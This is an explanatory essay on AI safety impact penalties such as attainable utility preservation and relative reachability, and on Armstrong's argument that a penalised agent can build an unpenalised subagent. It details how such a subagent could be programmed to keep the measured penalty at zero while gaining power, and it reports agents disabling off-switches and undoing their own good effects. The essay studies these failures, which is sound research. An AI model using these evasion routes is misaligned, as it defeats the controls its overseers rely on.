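# How a subagent can defeat attainable-utility impact penalties

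## What an auxiliary-goal penalty measures

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers its score when it changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than its task requires. AI safety researchers took up the idea because a designer can rarely list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk straight through a vase in its way. The designer can add a rule about vases, but would then need rules for the carpet and the cat too. A general impact penalty would cover all of these, provided someone can define impact mathematically.

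*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers very powerful AI systems, for which even "cure this person's cancer" is a dangerous instruction, because killing the patient also destroys the cancer cells. It proposes an objective of the form U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R scores the impact and μ sets the weight on impact. Later proposals mostly keep this form and differ in how they define R.

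One well-known way to limit an agent's impact is to penalize actions that change how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began developing this approach in 2018 under the name attainable utility preservation (AUP). In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent under such a penalty could build a second agent, a subagent, leave the task to it, and incur little or no penalty. How far his argument applies depends on the details of the penalty, including which two states of the world it compares.

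### Rewards, policies and values

AUP belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment, including, for example, where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent chooses an action a, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function R assigns a number to what happens. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

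Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *RL Basics*, a set of notes on Stanford's website, gives the rule of thumb that an agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

The value V_R(s) is the expected discounted reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it followed the best policy for R. Turner calls this attainable utility. The action value Q_R(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy for R. Both measure what the agent could achieve, whether or not it intends to pursue R. Turner's first proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, illustrates this by contrasting the dollars a person has with the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally.

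### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the reward for the task, here written R0 and called the primary reward. The designer then supplies a set of auxiliary rewards. The agent never receives these; they serve only as gauges of its ability. One action, written ∅, consists of doing nothing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

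PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

with the sum running over the auxiliary rewards. For each one, the formula compares how well the agent could do at that goal after taking the action with how well it could do after a step of idleness, and adds up the differences regardless of sign. The agent then maximises

R0(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ_R Q_R(s, ∅).

The penalty is divided by SCALE because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward would otherwise double the penalty without changing the agent's abilities. Omitting the division changes how large a penalty is but never whether it is zero. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to the task, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's estimate of how badly R0 might fail to match what people want.

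A small case shows the arithmetic. An agent stands in a corridor, three squares from a red button. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 the first time the agent stands on the button, and γ is 0.9. The best policy for this reward is to walk straight there, so V_R is 0.9³, or 0.729. Every action uses up one step, which costs one more factor of 0.9:

| Action | Distance afterwards | Q_R | Penalty | Penalty / SCALE |
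|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 3 | 0.6561 | 0 | 0 |
| Step towards the button | 2 | 0.7290 | 0.0729 | 0.111 |
| Step away from it | 4 | 0.5905 | 0.0656 | 0.100 |

Both moves are penalized, even though the agent's own reward doesn't depend on the button. Suppose the agent gets a task reward R0 = 1 for reaching a spot four squares farther from the button. Discounted to the start, that reward is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the discounted penalties for the four steps total about 0.23, so the agent goes. With λ = 2, they total about 0.69, so the agent stays where it is.

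Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can exploit this by starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered the same procedure for their μ and distrusted it. The designer might try a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and the next setting might skip the useful range and be dangerous. No such jump occurs in the corridor, but the corridor contains nothing dangerous.

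The discount factor γ also affects the penalty. A single step away from the button reduces the agent's ability to reach it by a tenth at γ = 0.9, but by 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments. When γ was low, the experimental agents incurred large penalties for merely moving about, because with a short horizon what an agent can achieve depends on its immediate surroundings.

### Why ability stands in for impact

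The penalty's design assumes that harmful side effects nearly always change what the agent could do next, for a wide range of goals, so the formula has no term for specific harms such as broken vases. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making every product it could have made. The goal the designers intended but failed to specify correctly is probably among those affected. An agent that keeps its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals steady therefore has a fair chance of staying able to achieve the intended one, without being told which goal that is.

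The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from gaining power. An agent that acquires money, computing capacity or control over other people's equipment becomes better at almost anything, so a jump in ability across many unrelated goals is a sign that it has gained power. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives examples of both. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do nearly everything it could do before, while turning the planet into paperclips uses up the energy and matter that every other goal needs. For gains, a narrow improvement to an algorithm for the task at hand changes little, whereas a powerful and widely applicable optimisation method makes its owner better at pursuing nearly every goal.

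A second reason to penalize gains is to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent will be shut down if it does nothing. A shut-down agent can achieve no goal, so its auxiliary values after ∅ are close to zero, and avoiding shutdown raises them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where the agent moves one square at a time. The agent with full AUP left the off-switch alone, but an agent penalized only for losses disabled it.

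The same experiments provide evidence that arbitrary goals can serve this purpose. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to states, with no information about what counted as a side effect, and as few as five of them sufficed. But the worlds were tiny, and on a board with a handful of squares and one crate, most goals depend on the same few things. It is much less clear whether random goals would track the damage in a larger world. Later work has kept the formula. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), left it unchanged, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from it, then replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs.

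### A general form

AUP is one member of a family. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described the family by separating two things that earlier penalties had run together: the state with which the designer compares the present one, and the way of measuring the distance between them. With a slight change of sign convention, their general formula is

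D(s; s′) = Σ_k w_k f(V_k(s) − V_k(s′))

Here s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. The index k runs over the quantities the designer has chosen to measure, V_k(s) is the amount of quantity k in state s, and w_k is its weight, usually the same for every k. The summary function f turns each change into a penalty. The designer therefore has to choose what V_k measures, which baseline to use, and which f.

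For AUP, k runs over auxiliary rewards and V_k is attainable utility. The original formula's Q-values fit this form after one step of discounting. When the agent steps towards the button, s is the state two squares from it and s′ is the state three squares from it. The difference in V is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, which one step of discounting reduces to the 0.0729 in the table.

For relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, k runs over all possible states of the world, and V_k(s) measures how easily the agent can get from s to state k. It is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs under the best policy. A nearby state scores close to 1, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. In the corridor example, the square with the button has a reachability of 0.9³ from three squares away. The two measures agree when the auxiliary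 reward is 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, as long as the agent can collect it only once. This is why both groups treat relative reachability as a special case of attainable utility.

Relative reachability averages over all states to fix a defect in a simpler measure from earlier work on safe exploration, which checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. That measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more with no added penalty. Under relative reachability, each further broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows.

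Twenty billion questions, proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, measures the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities. The designer picks an enormous number of unrelated variables; the paper's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then has to keep the likely values of all of them close to what they would have been without it. No single variable matters much, but the hope is that an AI cannot take over much of the world without disturbing many of them at once. Variables too closely tied to the AI itself, such as its own electricity consumption, have to be left out.

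In its original form the penalty does not quite fit the general formula. It takes every possible combination of values, compares the probability of that combination with the AI on and with the AI off, and charges the largest difference it finds:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where V_w is the list of values in world w and X is the event that the AI gets switched on. The looser version in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one of the 2020 posts on subagents, charges for differences in the expected value of many variables. That version does fit, with k running over the variables.

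The same post distinguishes indexical from non-indexical penalties, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. A penalty is indexical if its definition refers to one particular agent and what that agent could do. AUP and relative reachability are both indexical because the V_k in each stands for what this agent could achieve or reach. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical. If the air pressure in Dhaka changes, the penalty is the same whether the AI changed it by itself or through some other machine.

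AUP differs most sharply from relative reachability in its summary function. AUP uses f(x) = |x|, which penalises gains and losses equally, while relative reachability uses f(x) = max(−x, 0), which penalises only losses. In the corridor, a one-sided function like this would penalise the step away from the button but not the step towards it. According to *Subagents and impact measures*, which summarises the 2020 posts, AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to ensure that the agent kept enough power to reach many different states.

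Either function works with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues tried all four combinations. With the inaction baseline, described below, agents with a loss-only penalty disabled an off-switch, while agents with a two-sided penalty left it alone. But the researchers noted that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

### Choosing the baseline

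The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It fails when other things in the world change. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small sushi restaurant environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry human, who eats it. The agent can collect its reward elsewhere in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, it permanently changes the world from its starting state. Under this baseline, agents with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. Researchers call this interference, meaning that the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop processes that have nothing to do with its task. Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline, which moved to block a pallet on its way to a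 human worker.

The inaction baseline removes the problem by setting s′ to the state that would exist by now had the agent done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of it, comparing against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The human eats the sushi even if the agent does nothing, so the eaten dish adds nothing to the agent's penalty. In the restaurant, every penalty with this baseline came close to the best possible score.

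The inaction baseline creates a different problem. Suppose the agent in the corridor walks two squares away from the button and stops. Under this baseline, s′ still has the agent three squares from the button, with a value of 0.729, while the actual value is now 0.9⁵, or 0.590. The agent incurs a penalty for the difference of 0.139 on every step it stays there, and it can end the penalties by walking back.

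In the second test world of Krakovna and colleagues, a vase rides a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good effects to reduce the penalty. It occurred with every version of the penalty that counted changes in both directions. One version of relative reachability, which had no discounting and penalized only losses, avoided it. Lifting the vase is reversible, so that version didn't penalize it, and the agent had nothing to offset.

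Designers moved to the stepwise inaction baseline for this reason. Now s′ is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to its last step and then done nothing. AUP already uses this baseline in its Q_R(s, ∅) term. The agent is penalized once for each action, when it acts. After it saves the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to break it, and it has no reason to touch the sushi either. Krakovna and colleagues found no interference and no offsetting under any penalty with this baseline, and they adopted it for relative reachability, which had originally used the inaction baseline.

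The penalty also misses some side effects. An agent driving a car along a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any point, so the baseline is a crash, and spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty by comparison. The penalty can also miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt receives only a small penalty at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which compares the state after the action with the state after doing nothing, once many further steps of inaction have followed each.

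When the agent chooses ∅, both terms inside the absolute value are Q_R(s, ∅), so the penalty is exactly zero. Turner and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since an agent should always be able to stay out of trouble by doing nothing. But the penalty is also zero while something the agent started earlier continues the work.

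## How a subagent can be built without penalty

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described the problem in late January 2020 in a post titled "Attainable utility has a subagent problem", since retitled *Appendix*. In the post's example, a penalised agent in a small grid world escapes the penalty by building a second agent. A commenter on Turner's first proposal had raised a similar worry in 2018, and Armstrong turned it into a worked example. Turner replied under the post that this was the main open problem in impact measurement, because the agent could make the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power.

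In February, Armstrong wrote a series of posts on how far the example generalised. On 24 February he combined them into one, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, admitting that the series was messy and that people hadn't understood it. The general construction comes from *In theory*, a 13 February post that he rewrote extensively after publishing it. Below, A is the penalised agent and S is the agent it builds.

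### The teleporter world

A stands in a very long corridor. It gets a primary reward R0 of 1 for pressing a blue button some distance away. Each turn, A can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. The top wall has an alcove every three squares, alternately one and two squares deep, with a glowing square at the back. If A steps on a glowing square, it permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful.

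To discourage that, the designer adds a single auxiliary reward R, which gives A a large amount Ω if it ever stands on a certain red button. No path connects the corridor to the button, so A can reach it only by teleporting, and the best policy for R is to walk to the nearest glowing square and jump. If the walk takes k turns and the jump takes one more, A's attainable utility for R is Ωγ^(k+1).

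A starts two moves from a glowing square. With γ = 0.9, the penalties under the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn, come out as follows:

| A's move | Turns to a glowing square afterwards | V_R afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay two moves away | 2 | 0.729Ω | 0 |
| Step farther away | 3 | 0.656Ω | 0.073Ω |
| Step closer | 1 | 0.810Ω | 0.081Ω |
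| Step from there onto the glowing square | 0 | 0.900Ω | 0.090Ω |

These figures use Armstrong's formulas, which compare the two states directly. AUP's Q-values include the step just taken, which multiplies every penalty by another 0.9 but doesn't affect the argument.

Whether A takes the shortcut depends on Ω. Suppose the blue button is 20 moves away and the penalty has a weight of 1. Walking earns 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Teleporting takes three turns and earns 0.729, minus a penalty of 0.081Ω for the first step and, after discounting, another 0.081Ω for the second. The jump incurs no penalty, because an agent that can teleport is one turn from the red button wherever it stands. Walking is better if Ω is above about 3.75.

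A therefore zigzags up and down the corridor as it walks, so that the nearest glowing square is always exactly two moves away. It presses the blue button without incurring a penalty or gaining any power, which is what the designer wanted. This depends on the regular spacing of the alcoves. If the only teleporters were at the ends of the corridor, walking towards the button would change A's distance from them and incur a penalty at every step, and with a large enough Ω the agent would stay put.

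Suppose there are robot parts within A's reach, and A assembles them into S in a square to one side. Throughout the building, A remains two moves from a glowing square and can still reach the red button fastest by walking to the teleporter itself. V_R therefore stays at 0.729Ω, and no step of the building incurs a penalty. When S is ready, A does nothing from then on. S walks into the alcove, gains the power to teleport, and reaches the blue button on its third turn.

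If the assembly takes ten turns, S presses the button on turn 13, which is worth about 0.25, twice what A could have earned by walking. A does better by building S whenever the walk would take more than three turns longer than the assembly. Building S also adds a robot to the world that can teleport anywhere, which is what the designer introduced R to prevent.

Turner asked why A should get a reward when S is the one on the blue button. Armstrong answered that R0 gives a reward whenever a robot is on the button. If the reward required A itself to be there, S could carry A to the button after, in Armstrong's words, "suitably crippling it". Most tasks that people would give a capable agent specify a result but not who must bring it about.

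Krakovna pointed out in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the auxiliary reward R in this world is given only when A itself reaches the red button, so nothing S does could trigger it. Under the simple stepwise baseline, A can build S without penalty even without this restriction, as in the illustrated summary, where any robot can trigger R.

Turner also complained that the example expands the list of actions without saying so, though Turner accepted the expansion as valid. A can make requests of S and load arbitrary programmes into it, including programmes whose next move depends on the past as well as the present state. The picture of a robot in a corridor doesn't suggest such abilities. Armstrong replied that they follow from A's ability to manipulate whatever is next to it. That seems right for the formula itself, since nothing in AUP forbids such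 actions and a real agent that can write software has them. The need for these actions helps explain why the problem never appeared in the earlier experiments, where the boards held no parts to build with.

### After S exists, the penalty is zero

Once S exists, A can avoid every later penalty by doing nothing (∅) on every turn, because the AUP penalty for ∅ is always zero, whatever S does. This holds even if S makes A far more powerful. For example, if S, now able to teleport, came back and offered to carry A to the red button on request, V_R could jump from 0.729Ω to as much as 0.9Ω. The penalty would still be zero, because AUP compares A's action with doing nothing, and A did nothing.

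The penalty can also collapse for impact measures that don't use attainable utility. If A did nothing on its last turn, the stepwise baseline state is the same as the actual state, so any sensible distance between them is zero. S therefore only needs to make sure that A can keep doing nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that S defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline, including twenty billion questions, which doesn't refer to any agent's abilities.

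There is a small exception when the world contains chance. A penalty that compares the actual state with a separately imagined one can then include differences due only to chance, so it partly measures how random the world is. The Q-value form of AUP avoids this because the two expected values it compares are identical.

Idling is the simplest option for A, but not the only one. If the designer made it impossible for A to do nothing, A could move back and forth between squares that are equally far from a teleporter. If the penalty counted only gains in ability, S could dismantle A with A's help, since A would lose abilities and gain none. Even if the penalty counted losses, S could first commit to teleporting to the red button within two turns if A ever asks, and then dismantle A. A would keep its attainable utility for R because it could ask, even though it never does.

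Krakovna saw little point in testing the stepwise baseline without an inaction rollout, since that version already misses delayed effects such as the vase on the conveyor belt. The objection is fair, because S is also a delayed effect of A's earlier actions. But S is much worse than the vase breaking, which happens once and does not benefit A. S keeps choosing whatever action best serves R0, even in circumstances A did not foresee, and A has a strong incentive to create it.

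### What S must do if A changes its mind

Building S can itself incur a penalty. When A completes S, the penalty depends on how well A could now do at R if it dropped its task and pursued R as well as possible, compared with how well it could have done if it had stayed idle that turn. A powerful helper would normally improve how well A could do at R a great deal, and a powerful rival would reduce it, so to avoid the penalty A has to build an S that does neither.

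The illustrated summary gives a very short programme for S that lets A build it without penalty. In its grid world, robots move only horizontally and vertically, and R gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on the red button. The button can be anywhere, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular layout. A assembles S on the square to its south, then programmes it to do nothing on its first two turns and whatever A would like after that. A attaches S's legs and switches it on only once the programme is in place.

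Throughout this process, A's best way to get the red button pressed is to go there itself. The two options are closest when the button is diagonally south-west of A, one step from S but two from A. A would need a turn to finish S, and S would need a turn to reach the button, so A does at least as well by walking.

S stays still for two turns after it is switched on. It is at most one square nearer the button than A and moves at the same speed, so if A set off for the button immediately, its two-turn head start would get it there before S could help or interfere. V_R is therefore the same with S as without it, and switching S on incurs no penalty. A then stands still instead of heading for the button, and after two turns S is free to act.

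Armstrong's rough generalisation is that A should programme S to respond to A's behaviour. If A starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, S helps or hinders A just enough to keep A's attainable utility for that goal unchanged. Once it is clear that A is not pursuing such a goal, S can act freely. The penalty is calculated from what would happen in the first case, but A ensures that only the second occurs.

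This can look circular, because the best policy for R depends on how S will react, and S's reaction depends on whether A is following that policy. A can avoid the circularity by giving S a cruder rule, such as getting out of the way as soon as A starts to move, so that S doesn't need to work out what A is trying to do. This rule fails for any auxiliary goal that A would best pursue by staying still for a while, because S would take A's stillness as a sign that it doesn't need to get out of the way. A could fix this by showing S its plans directly, which Armstrong assumes in the general case.

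### Building S in a single action

*In theory* separates having S from the process of making it by supposing that A can build S in one action, written build. The state is s, and A maximises R0 minus the AUP penalty. Armstrong assumes four things about S:

1. A can make its policy visible to S.
2. S can disassemble itself, by following a policy π_d.
3. S has some policy π_S under which the expected reward for each auxiliary R is no more than Q_R(s, ∅), the amount A could have got by idling for a turn and then pursuing R itself.
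4. On the next turn, and only then, S must follow a particular rule. If A has switched to the best policy for R, S follows π_d and takes itself apart. Otherwise S follows π_S.

The derivation takes a few lines. By definition, Q_R(s, build) is what A would collect for R if it built S and from then on followed the best policy for R. But S can see when A follows that policy, and it responds by taking itself apart. The world goes back to what it would have been without S, and A carries on pursuing R from there. A therefore collects exactly what it would have collected after doing nothing:

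Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

This holds for every auxiliary reward, so every term in the penalty is zero, and so is their sum.

Armstrong doesn't explain why the third assumption is there, but the derivation fails without it. An agent maximising R could sit still, so that S doesn't take itself apart, and let S follow π_S. If π_S produced more R than A could produce alone, sitting still would be the best policy for R. Q_R(s, build) would then exceed Q_R(s, ∅), and the penalty would no longer be zero. The third assumption rules this out by making S worse than A at pursuing each auxiliary goal.

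This condition does constrain S, but much less than AUP constrains A. It limits how much of each auxiliary reward S will actually bring about, while AUP limits how much A could bring about. S may learn to teleport, or acquire money and computers, as long as it doesn't then use them to satisfy R better than A would have. Armstrong thinks that a policy meeting the condition very probably exists, and that the hard part is finding one that also does well on R0.

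With arbitrary auxiliary rewards this seems plausible, because an agent working on something else will usually score worse on a random goal than an agent devoted to it. It is less plausible when S's work increases some auxiliary reward as a by-product. If R rewarded the total number of machines in the world, and S planned to build many, A would have to accept a penalty or find a less drastic plan. An auxiliary goal that closely resembles R0 is the hardest case, because S is built to do well at R0.

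S does not have to destroy itself. Any reaction avoids the penalty if it leaves A exactly as well off as it would have been without S. Armstrong says it would be surprising if no such reaction existed between S's most helpful and most obstructive behaviour, and S can produce one by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between helping and hindering. Suppose A alone would reach its auxiliary goal in three turns, worth 0.729 at γ = 0.9. With S's help it would take two turns, worth 0.81, and with S in the way four turns, worth 0.656. If S helps with probability 0.474 and hinders otherwise, A's expected reward is again 0.729. S needs to do this for only one goal at a time, because it can see which one A has taken up.

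An auxiliary reward could also depend directly on whether a second agent exists, so building S and idling would lead to different states by definition. Armstrong assumes that states aren't described this way, because recognising a subagent is itself a hard problem, but he adds that the construction doesn't need this assumption.

### How tightly S is bound

Flo, who summarised the January post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, raised an early doubt. Flo understood S as committed to balancing out any change in A's attainable utility, and wondered how much this would constrain a powerful S.

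Armstrong's first answer was that there is no separate commitment. S has the same objective as A, including the penalty, but the penalty depends only on A's abilities. S can therefore grow as powerful as it likes and keep the penalty low by strengthening or weakening A as needed.

Flo was right not to be satisfied. Weakening A should incur a large penalty, because creating something that will later weaken A lowers A's attainable utility at the moment of building. The conditional programme resolves this better than Armstrong's first reply did. S weakens A only if A isn't pursuing R, while Q_R(s, build) forecasts what A could achieve for R by pursuing it, so the possibility of being weakened doesn't lower that forecast.

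Armstrong pointed Flo to the later post and said that S apparently need not be constrained except on its first action. That is slightly too strong. S's later conduct also affects the forecast made when S is built, because A could choose to wait and benefit from it. S's plan therefore has to satisfy the third assumption for more than one turn, but it can include gaining any amount of power.

A separate comment under the January post gives perhaps the clearest short account of the trick. The calculation treats A specially, by working out what would follow if A's goals changed. It treats S as a known part of the surroundings, and A can choose S so that it reacts suitably to exactly those hypothetical changes. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the trick.

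### Building S piece by piece

No real agent will build another in one action. *In theory* therefore distinguishes the smallest penalty a clever construction could incur, which is zero by the argument above, from the penalties A would incur in practice at each step. Armstrong expected most of the discussion to be about the penalties in practice, and called this the point of his argument "where there is the most to criticise".

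Building S can incur a penalty because even a half-finished robot is useful to A. Suppose A is eight turns from the red button, S takes six turns to assemble, and a finished S can reach the button in two. At the start, A can get the button pressed in eight turns, either by going there itself or by building S, so V_R is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If S is a general-purpose robot that will do whatever A finally programmes it to do, each turn of assembly cuts the time needed to press the button by one turn. By the time S is complete, V_R has risen to 0.81, and A has been penalised for the whole rise, about 0.38 in total, before S has done anything.

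Armstrong's remedy is to settle the programme before building the body. A designs the right policy, fixes it in hardware, builds S around it, and adds the legs and the power switch last, so A never has a nearly complete robot that it could send to the red button. The programme must also be hard to replace. In the example, rewiring S would have to take at least six turns. Otherwise A could rewire a finished S to reach the button sooner than A could walk there, and V_R would rise.

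Even designing S might incur a penalty. Turner originally argued for the penalty on the grounds that a widely applicable optimisation method makes its owner better at nearly everything, and the design of a very capable S could well be such a method. In the idealised formula thinking takes no time, so A gains nothing by working out the design in advance and incurs no penalty. An agent with limited computing power would need time to work out the design, and might become measurably more able once it had.

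Flo raised a further difficulty. If A can make robots, much of its ability to reach any given goal may come from the robots it could make for that goal. If a simple single-purpose robot is easier to make than a general and powerful one, then using the parts for S could destroy many of these options. AUP penalises losses as well as gains, so the penalty might be large enough to stop A from building S.

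In the same example, if assembly took four turns instead of six, A could have a helper on the red button in six turns, so V_R would start at 0.53. As soon as A committed the parts to an S that would never help with R, A would have to walk to the button itself. V_R would drop to 0.43, and A would incur a penalty of about 0.10.

According to a footnote in the illustrated summary, S will probably have to compensate A for the resources it used up, and A could also cause itself problems by building S where it blocks A's own path. Compensation is possible in this case because A can programme S so that, if A takes up R, the red button is pressed exactly six turns later. For example, if A switches to R with three turns of assembly left, it finishes S, and S waits one turn and then runs for the button. V_R is 0.53 throughout.

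That takes some precision, and S has to know when A has changed its plan. With many auxiliary rewards, S would need a similar promise for every goal that the parts could have served. An S able to keep all those promises would resemble the general-purpose agent that A had to avoid designing, and the method works only if A can't use S's abilities any sooner. The formula doesn't rule this out, but it demands much more than standing still for two turns.

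Armstrong points out in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that building S can incur some penalty, as long as it is smaller than the penalty for A's other ways of doing something useful. Doing nothing forever would incur even less, but a designer will adjust the penalty or the reward until A acts. An ordinary plan may disturb some auxiliary values at every step of the task, whereas A is penalized for S only during the assembly. This is a problem for Turner and colleagues' procedure of lowering λ until the agent does something useful, because if S is the route to the blue button with the smallest penalty, the first useful thing A does will be to build S.

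Armstrong argues that an agent could plausibly build S without penalty in the general case. Nobody has proved that every way of building S must trigger the penalty, some ways demonstrably don't, and a superintelligent agent has far more actions to choose from than a robot in a corridor. The lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence by itself, and a designer could reasonably hope that a large and varied set of auxiliary rewards would penalize each step of the assembly. But the agents that would fail to avoid the penalty are mostly weak, and designers want impact penalties mainly for strong agents.

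## Whether looking further ahead closes the gap

Since A receives no penalty for what S does once S exists, the natural remedy is an inaction rollout. It compares two predicted futures, one in which the agent acts and then stays idle, and one in which it is idle from this turn on. Any difference between them counts as an effect of the action, even if it appears much later.

### Comparing two idle futures

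If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two turns later, it is broken in one future and whole in the other from then on. To turn this into a number, Krakovna and colleagues replace each measured quantity V_k with its rollout value:

RV_k(s) = (1 − γ) · [V_k(s) + γ·V_k(s₁) + γ²·V_k(s₂) + …]

Here s₁ is the state reached from s after one turn of doing nothing, s₂ the state after two turns, and so on. RV_k is a weighted average of V_k over the whole idle future, with nearer turns counting for more. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty keeps its general form, Σ_k w_k f(RV_k(s) − RV_k(s′)).

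Suppose V is 1 as long as the agent can still keep the vase whole and 0 once the vase has broken, and γ is 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, V is 1 for two turns and 0 from then on, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. The agent receives a penalty equal to the difference, 0.81, as soon as it puts the vase down. If the belt were longer and the vase fell after ten turns, the penalty would be 0.35.

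*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), another version of the AUP paper, gives an example of how much a one-turn comparison can miss. An off-switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two turns, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ). Idling for a turn is worth γ/(1 − γ), nearly as much, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second turn. The penalty for disabling it at once is the difference, which is 1. With γ = 0.996, staying on is worth 250, so the penalty is only 0.4 per cent of what the agent gains. In the paper's experiments, an AUP agent without rollouts failed the off-switch test.

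Their agents with rollouts compared the two futures at a single later point, the ninth time step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards, which A could exploit by programming S to sit still until the tenth. The weighted average has no cut-off. If S waits n turns, the penalty and the value of the task reward that S eventually earns are both multiplied by γⁿ, so A gains nothing by making S wait.

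### Krakovna's reply

Krakovna argued in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that, with rollouts, the future in which A builds S includes what S goes on to do. If an auxiliary reward is given when anyone presses the red button, and S is going to press it, A incurs a penalty for building S. A can then avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna thought this limited the problem, because the designer can choose rewards so that any subagent will achieve at least one.

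Krakovna's example was a reward for reaching any state except the one before A built S. If nothing else in the world changes, the idle future without S stays in that state forever. The future with S contains a different state at least once, so the two rollouts differ and A is penalised. Armstrong objected that this would require a general definition of a subagent, a problem he considers unsolvable. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, not tell the other states apart.

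The reward needs no definition of a subagent, as Krakovna rightly says, but it is a weak defence. The starting state is the state before S only if A builds S in one action, on its first move. If A first steps to one side, the world has already left the starting state in both idle futures, so the reward is the same with or without S and adds nothing to the penalty for building S. A is penalised for the step to the side, but it would be penalised equally for the first step of any other plan.

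Even a penalty on S deters A only if A's other useful plans incur smaller penalties. Armstrong argued that S has an advantage here because it can control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than actions without an intelligent helper can. Krakovna agreed that this was the right comparison, but pointed out that the penalty for S would still reflect any impact S went on to have in the rollouts.

How well it does so depends on the formula. Krakovna and colleagues average each quantity over time before they compare the two futures, so an early loss can cancel a later gain. Suppose S lowers some V by 0.10 for five turns and then keeps it 0.07 above the baseline. With γ = 0.9, the first five turns carry 41 per cent of the weight and the rest carry 59 per cent, so the average hardly changes and the penalty is close to zero. Armstrong's post *(In)action rollouts* considers a stricter measure, which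 applies f to the difference on every turn before adding up the results. With the same weights, A's penalty for S's behaviour would be about 0.08. An S with fine control can keep the penalty low under either measure, but under the stricter one it has to match the baseline turn by turn.

### The winding road

Krakovna also acknowledged a way in which rollouts could make S more attractive. Rollouts assume that the agent will do nothing after its current action, which for the car on the winding road means crashing at the next bend. Each time the agent steers around a bend, the predicted crash moves to the following one, and the agent is penalized for the change even though it has only stayed on the road.

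Suppose V is 1 while the car is whole and 0 after a crash, the road bends every five turns, and γ is 0.9. If the agent does nothing at a bend, the car crashes immediately and the rollout value is 0. If it steers, the car stays whole until the next bend, and the rollout value is 0.41. A penalty on both gains and losses is therefore 0.41 per bend, or 8.2 over twenty bends.

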